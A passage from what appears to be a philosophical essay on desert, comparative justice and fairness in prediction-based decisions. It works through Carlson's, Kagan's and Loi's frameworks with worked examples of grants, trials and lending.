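Erik Carlson proposed a further test. If everyone is equally deserving and there is a fixed amount of welfare to share, the best outcome should give everyone the same amount.

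The simple fit formula fails this test. Suppose two people each deserve 20 units, but there are only 20 to share. If each gets 10, each contributes 10 − 10 = 0, and the total is 0. If one gets all 20, that person contributes 20 and the other contributes −20, so the total is again 0. The totals are equal because anyone who has w units and deserves a larger number, d, contributes w − (d − w), or 2w − d. Each extra unit therefore adds 2 to the total, whoever receives it, until that person has all they deserve. The multiplier also fails, since every unit counts 20 times whichever of the two gets it.

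Carlson's own formula avoids the tie by making large shortfalls disproportionately bad. *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice* (Arrhenius, 2007) presents the contribution of a person who falls short as d − (d − w)ᵏ, where k is greater than 1. If k = 2, a person on 10 units contributes 20 − 10² = −80, and a person on none contributes 20 − 20² = −380.

| Division of 20 units | Multiplier total | Simple fit total | Carlson's total (k = 2) |
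|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 400 | 0 | −160 |
| 20 and 0 | 400 | 0 | −360 |

Arrhenius proves more generally that equal shares are best among equally deserving people if a unit improves the fit more when its recipient is further from what he or she deserves. For example, suppose two people each deserve 10 units, one has 3 and the other has none, and there are 3 more to give. Giving them to the person who has none improves the fit more, so 3 each is better than 6 and 0. Repeating this reasoning pair by pair in a larger group leads to equal shares for everyone.

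This result weakens one argument for comparative justice. Carlson's principle sounds comparative, but it follows from a theory that assesses each life separately and then adds up the results. Someone who cares only about noncomparative desert can therefore prefer to divide a fixed amount equally among equals. *Should Desert Replace Equality* examines Shelly Kagan's related suggestion that people who want to help whoever is worse off may be assuming that most people are equally deserving.

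Carlson's formula has the odd implication that we could improve the world just by making people less deserving. A person who deserves 20 units and has 10 contributes −80 to the world's value. If that person became less virtuous and deserved only 10, the contribution would rise to 10. Arrhenius objects that this should not be possible. His theory avoids it by comparing degrees of fit only between lives with the same level of desert.

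### Kagan's Y-gap

Kagan thinks that a complete account of desert also needs a comparative part. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he begins with a graph for each person that shows how good an outcome is, from the standpoint of desert, at each level of that person's welfare. The graph is shaped like a mountain and peaks at the level the person deserves. For people who deserve good lives, the slope is gentler on the side of having too much than on the side of having too little. The more they deserve, the gentler the slope on the side of having too much.

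The Y-gap is the vertical drop from the peak of a person's graph to his or her actual position on the slope. In Kagan's view, two people are doing equally well, comparatively speaking, when their Y-gaps are the same. Suppose that Smith deserves 10 units but has 20, and that nobody can change this. If each surplus unit lowers his graph by 0.5, his Y-gap is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Jones deserves 20 units, and each surplus unit lowers his graph by only 0.4, so to have the same Y-gap he needs 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 surplus units, or 32.5 in all. Giving him the same surplus as Smith would put him at 30, and giving him twice what he deserves, as Smith has, would put him at 40. These slopes are invented, but they show that people with equal Y-gaps need not have equal surpluses or the same ratio of what they have to what they deserve.

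The philosopher Kerah Gordon-Solmon argues that Kagan's conception of comparative desert violates the demands of fairness, even though it is supposed to express the idea that the satisfaction of people's desert claims should be fairly distributed between them. The example suggests how this could happen. With 32 units, Jones would already have a larger surplus than Smith, and it is not obvious that he could complain of unfair treatment, yet equalising their Y-gaps would mean giving him another half unit.

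Wu instead identifies fairness with comparative desert. Like the philosopher Larry Temkin, he applies the word "fairness" to how people fare relative to one another, not just to procedures. He draws on John Broome's theory that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. On this theory, a man who owes two people £10 each and pays neither has treated them fairly, although he has wronged both. The philosopher Brad Hooker disagrees and thinks a man with only £10 should pay them £5 each. Wu sides with Broome, because each creditor's complaint is about a broken promise, not about the other creditor.

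### Levelling down

If the court could raise Eve's sentence to ten years after all, she would be worse off and nobody would be better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. Many people would still think it an improvement, but only because Eve would then serve the sentence she deserves. They could judge this without knowing anything about Adam, so the case does not support the comparative view.

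A better test is to move someone further from what they deserve. Suppose that Adam and Eve each deserve two years in prison, that Adam is serving ten and Eve five, and that nobody can shorten Adam's sentence. Raising Eve's to ten would harm her, help nobody and make her punishment even more excessive. If equal treatment of equals is valuable in itself, the change would still be good in one respect, which many people find impossible to believe.

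Hurka accepts it. He calls noncomparative principles individualistic and comparative ones holistic, and argues that a theory of punishment needs both. But he does not claim that levelling down is always better overall, because he thinks punishing people too much is worse than punishing them too little by the same amount. The harm of lengthening Eve's sentence could therefore always outweigh the gain in equality, though shortening a deserved sentence might sometimes be right.

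Hurka uses this reasoning to defend a familiar argument against the American death penalty. If juries sentence black murderers to death more often than white murderers who are equally guilty, the state should spare them all, even if they all deserve to die. David Dolinko objected that the argument would require abolishing punishment altogether. If the state replaced execution with 25 years in prison, juries might give white murderers only 20. The state would then have to reduce everyone's sentence to 20 years, and so on down to nothing. Hurka replies that each further reduction loses more desert than the one before, so at some point the gain in equality no longer outweighs the loss in desert.

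In *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, Feit and Kershnar reject comparative desert because of levelling down. They describe two saints, Sebastian and Thomas, who each deserve 20 units of welfare. Sebastian has 8 and Thomas has 4. After separate plane crashes, each lives alone on a different island for the rest of his life. Sebastian loses part of his hand to an infection, which reduces him to 4 units. If comparative desert mattered, his loss would be less bad than if Thomas had never existed. Feit and Kershnar see no difference between the two cases.

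The example is persuasive about the value of outcomes in general, but less so about courts. Nobody decided how much welfare each saint would have, so neither can complain about anyone's decision, whereas the same judge sentenced both Adam and Eve. One could think an infection does no good by making two strangers equal, yet still require a judge to treat like cases alike.

Arrhenius instead objects that comparative desert is either redundant or absurd. If more welfare always makes an outcome better, even for people who already have more than they deserve, then levelling down is always worse overall, and comparative desert can never change our verdict on it. Retributivists reject that assumption because they do not want criminals to prosper. But if one vicious criminal is living in luxury in the Caribbean while another is serving a sentence that is slightly too short, comparative desert gives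 us a reason to release the prisoner and let him live in luxury too, which no retributivist would welcome. Hurka could answer that this reason exists but that much stronger reasons outweigh it.

### Pay with no absolute standard

God's reply to Adam assumes that we can say what Adam deserves without mentioning Eve. Hurka argues that this is true of punishment but not of pay. Executing people for stealing cars would be too severe even if every car thief were punished that way. But if everyone's income in two economies were proportional to contribution and effort, incomes could still be much higher in one because it had better technology. As long as people in both were equally happy, Hurka thinks they would get what they deserve to the same degree, because economic desert determines what people should earn relative to one another, but not the absolute amount.

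If Hurka is right, an employer cannot answer an underpaid worker as God answered Adam, because she does not deserve any particular amount independently of what her colleagues earn. The employer could still claim on other grounds that she is overpaid. James Christensen, Tom Parr and David Axelsen defend a version of this claim. They argue that millionaire salaries are unjust, so women who earn them have no claim of fairness to be paid as much as their male counterparts. They accept that paying these women less because of their gender expresses disrespect. Barclay and McKenna, in *On not holding women to higher standards of justice than men*, defend gender justice even for millionaires. On Hurka's account, desert alone could not show that these salaries are too high, but it could show that a woman should earn as much as a man who contributes the same and works as hard.

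## Merit as a variable with no theory attached

People who disagree about whether pay should reflect effort or contribution can still agree that equally deserving workers should get equal pay. Some philosophers and computer scientists have used this common ground to define undeserved inequality without choosing a desert base. Their definitions use a variable, J, which stands for effort, contribution or need, depending on the theory of justice.

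### From effort to a placeholder

Economic models of equality of opportunity already included such a variable. They divide the facts about a person into circumstances, such as race, which should not affect how well the person does, and effort, which may. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, kept the division but replaced "effort" with "desert". They argued that this category should include every legitimate source of unequal outcomes, even those unrelated to effort.

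In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) use "desert*" to mean anything that justifies unequal outcomes independently of the procedure that produced them. The asterisk distinguishes it from ordinary desert. Desert* may be need, responsibility or ordinary desert, and it may vary with the context. They call it a "mere placeholder", and J measures how much of it a person has. The standard can come from an institution as well as from a philosopher. If a foundation's charter reserves its grants for students with high marks, an auditor can set J to marks and check the grants against that aim, whether or not the aim is a good one.

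Cangiotti and Loi use the same variable, J, in their work on courts. They call it merit or desert but do not mean to endorse meritocracy. For a defendant, J = 1 means innocent and J = 0 means guilty. J can also combine several features. J stands for the merit itself, not for anyone's record of it, which may be biased.

J always belongs with a particular outcome, U. In Cangiotti and Loi's examples, the relevant feature is need when the outcome is welfare assistance, excellence when it is a prize, and responsibility for a crime when it is punishment. With both variables in place, there are two kinds of inequality:

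- An inequality is undeserved if two people have the same J but different U.
- An inequality is deserved if two people have different J and different U.

Cangiotti and Loi also call undeserved inequalities unjust, but not necessarily unfair. They use "unfair" only for procedures that give different prospects to equally deserving members of different groups.

Other researchers commit to a particular kind of merit. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) measures effort by multiplying a person's disadvantage, such as childhood poverty, by how fast some relevant feature has changed. If two borrowers improve their finances at the same rate, the one who grew up poor has the higher score. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) treats the deserved decision as a hidden variable that reflects a person's actions, efforts or abilities. Someone who thinks only need matters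 would reject both proposals but could still use J.

The neutral definition also permits bad theories. Yaghini and colleagues asked people on a crowdsourcing platform to compare pairs of hypothetical defendants and choose which one more deserved a lenient decision and which one would benefit more from it. They then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature. Participants wanted race, gender, age and criminal history to count, as well as whether the defendant would reoffend. If someone included race in J because of such answers, unequal treatment of black and white defendants could become deserved by definition. Yaghini and colleagues do not recommend settling moral dilemmas by average opinion, but the definition does not exclude race, so an objection to including it has to come from a theory of justice.

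### Four students and two grants

Suppose a foundation has two grants and four applicants. Ana is needy and has high marks. Cleo has high marks but is not needy. Ben is needy and has low marks, and Dan is not needy and has low marks. The foundation gives the grants to Ana and Cleo, which leaves four pairs of a winner and a loser.

| Winner and loser | J is marks | J is need | J is the same for everyone |
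|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Deserved | Undeserved | Undeserved |
| Ana and Dan | Deserved | Deserved | Undeserved |
| Cleo and Ben | Deserved | Deserved | Undeserved |
| Cleo and Dan | Deserved | Undeserved | Undeserved |

If marks justify a grant, all four inequalities are deserved. If need does, Ben can complain that Ana got a grant although he is equally needy, and Dan can make the same complaint about Cleo. The last column represents the view that nothing about the students justifies giving one more than another, which makes every inequality undeserved. The foundation could not have avoided this by choosing other winners, because two indivisible grants among four people always leave four unequal pairs.

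The odd entry is the one for Cleo and Ben when J is need. Ben needs a grant and Cleo does not, yet Cleo gets it. The inequality counts as deserved because they differ in J, even though Ben should get the grant under a need-based theory.

It also matters how someone combines need and marks. If each counts for one point, Ana has two points, Cleo and Ben have one each, and Dan has none. The only undeserved inequality is then between Cleo and Ben. But if J records both features separately, the four students have four different values and no inequality is undeserved. Very precise marks have the same effect. If J is the exact mark, students who scored 69 and 70 have different values, so paying only the second creates a deserved inequality. Someone has to decide which differences are large enough to matter, and that decision is part of the theory of justice.

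The choice of U can also change the result. Suppose Ben has £1,000 in savings, Dan has £5,000, and the foundation finds another £4,000 and gives it to Ben. If J is the same for everyone and U is the grant, Ben has an undeserved advantage. If U is the money each student has afterwards, both have £5,000 and there is no inequality. Kuppler and colleagues describe strict egalitarianism in the second way, as a rule that takes account of what people already have and allocates resources to make the final distribution as equal as possible. An egalitarian of this kind who wants U to be the grant must therefore include poverty in J.

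### The trial example by sex

In Cangiotti and Loi's invented population, the court convicts 75 per cent of the guilty and 10 per cent of the innocent among both men and women, but a larger share of the men are guilty.

| | Guilty | Innocent | Guilty and convicted | Innocent and convicted | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 400 | 31.7% |
| Women | 500 | 3,500 | 375 | 350 | 18.1% |
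| All | 2,500 | 7,500 | 1,875 | 750 | 26.25% |

(The 2022 preprint misstates the total population and at one point swaps the two conviction rates, but its counts of convictions agree with these.)

The court convicts men much more often than women, a gap of about 13.5 percentage points. The whole gap comes from J. A guilty defendant is 65 points more likely to be convicted than an innocent one, and a third of the men are guilty but only an eighth of the women. The gap is therefore

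(0.75 − 0.10) × (1/3 − 1/8) ≈ 0.135.

If a third of the women were guilty, the court would convict 31.7 per cent of them too. In this case the court treats equally deserving men and women alike, so the difference in raw conviction rates does not show unequal treatment.

The court still produces a great deal of undeserved inequality, because it convicts some guilty people and acquits others, and does the same with the innocent. One way to measure this is to use the variance of the outcomes, which is the average squared distance from their mean. Statisticians can split a variance exactly into two parts:

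variance of U = variance between J classes + average variance within J classes

The J classes here are the guilty and the innocent. With acquittal as 1 and conviction as 0, the variance in any class is the share convicted times the share acquitted. The calculation has three steps:

1. Among the guilty, the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and among the innocent it is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The guilty are a quarter of the population, so the average within the classes is 0.25 × 0.1875 + 0.75 × 0.09 ≈ 0.1144.
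2. Between the classes, the variance is the product of their shares of the population and the square of the gap between their conviction rates: 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.65² ≈ 0.0792.
3. The two parts add up to 0.1936, which is also what we get from the whole population directly: 0.2625 × 0.7375.

The difference between guilty and innocent defendants accounts for 41 per cent of the variance. The other 59 per cent is among defendants who deserve the same verdict, even though the court decides 86 per cent of cases correctly.

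Another way to measure undeserved inequality is to count pairs, as with the grants. Of the about 19.4 million pairs of a convicted and an acquitted defendant, 6.2 million, or 32 per cent, consist of two people who are equal in J. This is much lower than the 59 per cent from the variance, because each class is weighted by its size in the variance but by the square of its size in the pair count. How much of the inequality is undeserved therefore depends on which measure is used.

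### Courts that treat equals equally and wrongly

In nearly 470,000 of the 13.1 million pairs with a deserved inequality, the court convicted an innocent person and acquitted a guilty one. The two people differ in J, so the inequality between them counts as deserved under the definition. Some simple but terrible courts therefore produce no undeserved inequality at all.

| Court | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Undeserved inequality | Wrong verdicts |
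|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 2,500 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Convicts everyone | 2,500 | 7,500 | None | 7,500 |
| Acquits everyone | 0 | 0 | None | 2,500 |
| Convicts only the innocent | 0 | 7,500 | None | 10,000 |
| Court in the example | 1,875 | 750 | Some | 1,375 |

A court that convicts everyone treats all innocent defendants alike. A court that convicts all the innocent and acquits all the guilty also treats equals equally, and all the variance in its verdicts is between the J classes. The court in the example is the only one in the table with any undeserved inequality, but only the perfect court makes fewer mistakes.

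Cangiotti and Loi call courts that convict or acquit everyone degenerate, and a court that convicts only the innocent unreasonably unjust. Their verbal description of a perfect procedure is one that gives equal outcomes to people who deserve the same treatment and unequal outcomes to people who deserve different treatment. The court that convicts only the innocent fits this description. Their formula excludes it by adding the requirement that the probability of conviction be 1 for the guilty and 0 for the innocent.

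The same gap appears in a grading example in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024). A teacher marks the papers of students who all deserve a B. If everyone gets a B, there is no inequality, but Hertweck, Heitz and Loi concede in a footnote that giving everyone a D would also pass the test of equality.

We also need a rule of fit, which matches each value of J to the outcome it justifies. For a criminal verdict, the rule is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. With such a rule, we can say that the innocent person in each of those 470,000 pairs has a complaint, and so does Ben if need justifies a grant. The rule also applies to people who get equal outcomes but deserve different ones, as when a court convicts everyone.

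Rules of fit differ in how much information about J they require. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) proposes ranking people by the strength of their claim. A bank with ten loans and a hundred applicants, for example, might lend to the ten with the best repayment history. This requires only the order of the claims, not their exact strength. Kuppler and colleagues describe a more demanding rule, under which justice requires minimising the absolute difference between what people deserve and what they have. Applying it requires measuring desert and resources on scales where the size of a difference is meaningful, and comparing them across people.

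Whether an inequality is deserved is a separate question from how large it should be. Suppose grants can vary in amount and marks justify the differences. The foundation could give Ana £5,000 and Ben £4,900, or give her £5,000 and him nothing. Ana has the higher marks and gets more either way, so neither the basic definition nor a ranking rule can show that the first difference is too small or the second too large. Similarly, a court could release every innocent defendant and imprison every thief for life, and criticising that sentence requires a view about how much punishment theft deserves. Kuppler and colleagues' rule could assess the size of such differences, but only if there is a deserved amount to compare it with, and Hurka doubts that there is one for pay.

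### Circularity

The definitions may seem circular, because J is whatever justifies unequal outcomes, and an inequality is unjust when J does not justify it. Cangiotti and Loi say the circularity is intended, because they want their conclusions to hold whether need, responsibility or contribution justifies inequality.

The circularity is harmless as long as J is specified independently of the definition. An examiner might define a wrong answer as one that differs from the answer key. This doesn't supply the correct answers, but an examiner who has a key can use the definition to sort right answers from wrong ones. Two examiners with different keys can also find exactly where they disagree. Similarly, the foundation and its critics can agree on who won, who is needy and who has high marks, and see that they disagree about what should go into J.

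People must decide what J is without inferring it from the outcomes, because otherwise the definition is useless. Suppose the foundation noticed that both winners had high marks and both losers had low ones, and inferred that marks must justify the grants. By that reasoning, J is whatever separated the winners from the losers, and no foundation could ever make an undeserved award. The same mistake in the trial example would be to replace guilt with X, the facts that actually determine the verdict. Everyone with the same X gets the same verdict, so the undeserved share of the variance would fall from 59 per cent to zero without any verdict changing.

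A definition compatible with every theory can still help settle arguments, because it commits people to the consequences of what they have already accepted. It cannot show Ben that marks matter more than need. But a foundation that defends its grants by citing marks owes an explanation to any losing applicant whose marks were as high as Ana's. Someone who objects that the court convicts more men than women must argue either that the court treats equally guilty or equally innocent people differently, or that guilt should not decide who goes to prison.

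### Theories with no prior claims

J can represent many theories, but only those under which people have claims before the procedure begins. Loi and colleagues therefore exclude pure procedures, such as a fair election, as Cangiotti and Loi also do.

A lottery among people with equal claims shows the problem with including such procedures. Before the draw, nothing about the winner justifies a better outcome, so J is the same for everyone. The prize is then an undeserved inequality and, in Cangiotti and Loi's vocabulary, an unjust one. Someone who regards the lottery as a pure procedure thinks the fair draw makes the result just. We could agree with them by defining J as having the winning ticket, but then the outcome would determine J.

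Historical theories of entitlement raise a similar difficulty. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick held that a distribution is just if people acquired their property justly or received it through voluntary transfers from those who had. Suppose Ana gives her grant to Cleo. Cleo now has two grants and Ana has none, although neither their marks nor their needs have changed. If the first distribution was just, Nozick would say this one is too, because Ana was free to give her money away. We could set J to whatever each person has a valid title to, but the gift itself created Cleo's title to the second grant. J would then change with every voluntary transfer, so it could not serve as a prior standard for judging the result.

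Entitlement can still fill J in some cases. If a court must decide which of two people owns a house, one of them may have a valid title before the hearing. The court can get this wrong, just as it can get guilt wrong, so title can fill J. The difficulty arises when people's choices during the process create the claims that are supposed to justify its outcome.

### Equal claims and unequal shares

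Kuppler and colleagues argue that statistical measures based on equality of opportunity suit allocations by deservingness, but not allocations that aim at equality, sufficiency or priority. Sufficiency means that everyone should have enough, and priority means that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Varying the content of J seems to answer this objection. An egalitarian can give everyone the same J. Someone who cares about sufficiency can define J as whether a person has too little, and someone who favours priority can define it as how badly off the person is.

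This works when people's situations give them different claims. It fails when their claims are equal but the theory still recommends unequal shares. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi give an example they credit to Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need at least five units of food to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets four units, all ten die. Giving five units each to eight people saves eight lives. All ten have the same need and so the same J, yet the unequal division gives enough food to as many people as possible.

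*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) deals with such cases by separating two choices. The first is the claim differentiator, which is another name for J and identifies people with equal moral claims. The second is a pattern of justice, which determines how benefits should be distributed among those people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same separation. The patterns include equality, sufficiency, priority and maximin, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible.

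Suppose a training scheme can run in one of three ways, which would give two equally deserving trainees the following benefits. The priority score counts the worse-off trainee's benefit twice, and four units are enough for anyone.

| Option | Worse-off trainee | Better-off trainee | Priority score | Do both have enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 9 | 2 × 5 + 9 = 19 | Yes |
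| C | 3 | 14 | 2 × 3 + 14 = 20 | No |

Equality requires A. Maximin requires B, because the worse-off trainee has more under B than under any other option. Priority favours C if the worse-off trainee's benefit counts twice, as it does here, but B if it counts three times, because B then scores 24 and C scores 23. Sufficiency permits both A and B. The trainees' claims are equal throughout, so J alone cannot determine which option to choose.

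Baumann and colleagues use a medical example to show how equality can hurt everyone. A new drug cures a cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. Over the following year, a treated patient without side effects loses nothing, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, and a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8. Treatment is therefore worth the risk only if the chance of side effects is below one half. Minority patients face a higher risk because the researchers who tested the drug did not recruit a representative sample. All patients have an equal claim to benefit. The hospital treats those whose risk is below one half, so it treats a smaller share of minority patients.

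The hospital could equalise the treatment rates by treating more minority patients and fewer majority patients. But giving the drug to a minority patient with a 70 per cent risk would raise their average loss from 0.4 years to 0.56, and withholding it from a majority patient with a 30 per cent risk would raise theirs from 0.24 years to 0.4.

Part of the mistake is to count treatment as the benefit when patients want health. Correcting that would not remove the conflict with equality, because the hospital's original rule already gives each patient the better prospect. If majority patients still do better on average because their risks are lower, the hospital can achieve equality only by making their prospects worse.

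Maximin and the other patterns also cast doubt on whether undeserved inequalities are always unjust. The inequality in option B is undeserved, because the trainees have the same J, but a supporter of maximin prefers it to the equal division. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, suggest that someone could recognise that equal contributors ideally deserve equal shares and still object to levelling down. On this view, B contains an injustice that is worth accepting. But a supporter of maximin could also hold that B is fully just, in which case some undeserved inequalities are not unjust. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that their principle assumes equality and suggest exploring a maximin version.

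A defender of J might try to include maximin by broadening the variable. In option B, the better-off trainee's larger benefit comes with an improvement for the worse-off trainee. If J is anything that justifies inequality, perhaps it includes this property of the better-off trainee. Similarly, it may be a fact about Carritt's innocent man that hanging him would have had good consequences, but this is a strange kind of merit.

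It would also make J depend on what else is possible. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi point out that one can check equality or sufficiency from the actual distribution, whereas maximin requires a comparison with feasible alternatives. If it became possible to give both trainees nine units, the inequality in B would lose its justification, although neither trainee had changed. It seems clearer to let J describe people's claims and use a separate pattern for the rest.

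Everyone's outcome still has to be considered after the separation. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues imagine a bank that consults representatives of its customers. The representatives decide that only people who would repay a loan have a claim to benefit, and they choose maximin for the men and women in that group. A borrower who repays gains 10 units, and someone who would have repaid but is refused loses 1. The highest possible score is therefore 10, reached when everyone who would repay gets a loan. But the bank could also reach that score by lending to every applicant, including those who will default and lose 5 units each, because the score doesn't count defaulters. The rule of fit is missing again, since the score doesn't specify what should happen to people with the other value of J.

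Applying a pattern to groups can also change its meaning. Baumann and colleagues' version of sufficiency requires each group's average benefit to reach a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 units, and in a group of 100 people, 95 have 9 units each and five have 40 each. The average is 10.55, so the group passes although 95 members do not have enough. In their 2024 paper, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who had all worked on the earlier framework, reject this way of applying patterns to groups and instead compare the share of people in each group who reach the threshold.

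## How an outcome can be unjust without the procedure being unfair

The court in the trial example convicts 750 innocent people, who deserved acquittal as much as the 6,750 innocent people who got it. Yet its mistakes fall equally on men and women. One could call this court unfair because it treats equals unequally, or say that it reaches some unjust verdicts by a fair procedure.

### Why undeserved inequality is not enough

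Loi and colleagues argue against defining an unfair procedure as one that produces undeserved inequality. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. An imperfect procedure gets some people's outcomes wrong while getting the outcomes of equally deserving people right.
2. It therefore produces undeserved inequality.
3. If undeserved inequality made a procedure unfair, every imperfect procedure would be unfair.
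4. Practically every procedure available to courts, schools and lenders is imperfect.
5. The word "unfair" would then apply to all of them and could not tell them apart.

Loi and colleagues want to say that a procedure is unfair if it favours white people over black people in the United States, but may be fair if it happens to favour people born on odd dates. A theory of justice based on need cannot draw this distinction by itself, because race and birthdays are equally irrelevant to need. They draw it by considering which traits shape social life.

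The first step has exceptions, such as the court that convicts everyone. Under the rejected definition, that court would not be unfair, but one that decides most cases correctly would be.

A defender of the definition could reply that unfairness comes in degrees, so the word would still distinguish a court that wrongly convicts 75 people from one that wrongly convicts 750. But "unjust" already distinguishes them. The argument shows only that if we call undeserved inequality unfair, we need another word for courts whose mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others. It does not show that calling it unfair is a mistake.

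### Fair equality of chances

Loi and colleagues' own principle, fair equality of chances, requires that people equal in merit have the same expected outcome whatever their group:

E(U | J, G) = E(U | J)

The left side is the average outcome for people in a given group with a given merit, and the right side is the average for everyone with that merit. The equation must hold for every group and every value of J. Loi and colleagues write it as an equality between any two groups, which is equivalent, because if all the groups have the same average, that average is also the average for everyone with that merit.

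The court in the trial example satisfies the principle because the expected outcome is 0.9 for innocent men and women alike, and 0.25 for guilty men and women alike. The principle allows the figures for the innocent and the guilty to differ, and allows both to be far from what justice requires, which is 1 for the innocent and 0 for the guilty.

The principle is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. If prosecutors withheld evidence from all defendants, men and women could have equal prospects, but their trials would still be unfair for the reasons the Court of Appeal gave in the Horizon cases.

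Loi and colleagues support the principle mainly by appealing to intuition. If a court convicts 30 per cent of innocent black men and 20 per cent of innocent white men, they think the disparity is unfair at least pro tanto, meaning that it counts against the court but other considerations could outweigh it. They think this holds even if something other than race causes the disparity, provided that the cause is robustly correlated with race.

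The principle in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) is narrower. It forbids uneven risks of error that people face because of their protected or socially salient characteristics, so we would have to know why the court convicts more innocent black men before we could call the court unfair. It may also require a procedure to explicitly consider race, if that makes the risks equal.

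### Neutral luck

The idea behind fair equality of chances comes from economics. In models such as John Roemer's, which include only circumstances and effort, luck that society does not classify as a circumstance counts as effort. People who make the same effort should therefore end up with the same income.

Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy (2009), in *Equality of opportunity and luck*, added luck as a third factor. They pointed out that a society can cancel the effect of a random influence on people's lives, let it stand, or let it stand only if it is unrelated to people's circumstances. For example, two equally capable people may look for work, and only one may happen to hear of a good job. Equality of opportunity may not require anyone to compensate the other, but it probably does require that such luck be no more common in one ethnic group than in another. They call luck that meets this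 condition "even-handed".

They applied the idea to incomes in France between 1979 and 2000, grouping people by their fathers' occupations. Inequality of opportunity tended to fall over the period, and people faced very similar income risk whatever their social origin.

Loi and colleagues define luck as anything that affects the outcome, other than group membership, and that merit does not explain. In a trial, luck could include the hour of the hearing or a witness's poor memory. Luck is neutral if, among people equal in merit, the expected outcome does not depend on group membership. A procedure therefore satisfies fair equality of chances exactly when luck is neutral.

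Lefranc and colleagues treat neutral luck as a legitimate source of inequality, so nothing remains to correct. Loi and colleagues also changed this, holding that an outcome can be unjust even if the procedure is fair. This change is needed if the idea is to apply to courts. An innocent man imprisoned because a witness mistook him for somebody else has a strong claim to release, even if witnesses misidentify men and women equally often.

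The two principles also differ in what they compare. Suppose every student in one group gets a grant of £1,000, while each equally deserving student in another group tosses a coin for £2,000 or nothing. The expected grant is £1,000 in both groups, so the scheme satisfies fair equality of chances. But it fails Lefranc and colleagues' strict test, which requires equally deserving people to have the same chance of every possible amount. It also fails their weaker test, under which opportunities are unequal if everyone who likes money and dislikes risk would prefer the same group's prospects.

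If the coin toss were for £3,000 or £500, the second group's expected grant would be £1,750, so the scheme would violate fair equality of chances. It would still pass the weaker test, because a very cautious student could prefer the certain £1,000. A trial verdict has only two possible values, so the expected outcome determines the chance of each, and the principle gives the same result as the strict test.

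### The same number of mistakes

We can now change the trial example so that the court still convicts 750 innocent people, but more of them are men. Its treatment of the guilty stays the same.

| | Innocent people | Convicted in the original trial | Convicted in the varied trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 4,000 | 400 (10%) | 540 (13.5%) |
| Women | 3,500 | 350 (10%) | 210 (6%) |
| All | 7,500 | 750 (10%) | 750 (10%) |

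The court reaches as many unjust verdicts as before, but the procedure has become unfair because an innocent man is now more than twice as likely as an innocent woman to go to prison. His expected outcome is 0.865 and hers is 0.94, while the average for all innocent people is still 0.9.

The two measures of undeserved inequality used earlier, the variance and the count of pairs, do not change either. They depend only on how many innocent and how many guilty people the court convicts, not on who those people are. To detect the change, we have to divide the variance among the innocent again, this time by sex. The total is still 0.09, and the part between men and women is

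(4,000/7,500) × (3,500/7,500) × (0.135 − 0.06)² ≈ 0.0014.

This is less than 2 per cent of the total variance. The rest is between convicted and acquitted innocent people of the same sex. The small share does not show that the unfairness is trivial. Variance measures how much the verdicts differ, and it is a poor guide to how much the change matters to innocent men, 140 more of whom go to prison.

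An unfair procedure can also produce a less unjust outcome than a fair one. Suppose the court goes back to convicting 400 innocent men but still convicts only 210 innocent women, perhaps because it has found a better way to check evidence that mostly concerns women. It now convicts 610 innocent people instead of 750, and nobody's risk is higher than in the original trial. But the risk is 10 per cent for innocent men and 6 per cent for innocent women, so the procedure is unfair. The court could restore equality by convicting another 140 innocent women, but this would be a particularly objectionable case of levelling down.

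Loi and colleagues accept that the procedure with the least injustice may be unfair. They do not give fairness absolute priority, and they suggest that the best decision rule may have to balance it against efficiency. The court that convicts 610 innocent people is therefore unfair by the standard of fair equality of chances, but it does not follow that it should return to the old procedure.

### Four combinations, one of them empty

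There are four ways to combine just or unjust outcomes with a fair or unfair procedure:

| | Fair procedure | Unfair procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Always just outcomes | A court that makes no mistakes | None |
| Some unjust outcomes | The original trial, or a coin toss | The varied trial |

The top right cell is empty because a perfect court acquits every innocent person and convicts every guilty one. Innocent men and women then both have an expected outcome of 1, and guilty men and women both have 0. As Cangiotti and Loi point out, a perfect procedure is therefore fair to every group, though no court can achieve one.

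This holds for a procedure as a whole, but all of an unfair procedure's outcomes on a particular day can still be just. Suppose the court in the varied trial tries one innocent man and one innocent woman, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that it acquits both is 0.865 × 0.94, or about 81 per cent. If it does, both verdicts are just, even though the man faced a greater risk of wrongful conviction.

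The cell is also empty only if unfairness means that equally deserving members of different groups have unequal prospects. A trial like Suzanne Palmer's can reach the right verdict and still be unfair in another sense if the prosecution withheld evidence.

Lotteries belong in the bottom left cell. If the court tossed a fair coin for each verdict, every innocent defendant would have a 50 per cent chance of acquittal, whatever their sex, race or birthday. On average it would convict 3,750 innocent people and acquit 1,250 guilty ones, so half of its verdicts would be wrong. Other lotteries are worse. If 100 students apply for ten scholarships and exactly ten of them deserve one, a fair random draw will on average unjustly give nine of the scholarships to students who do not deserve them.

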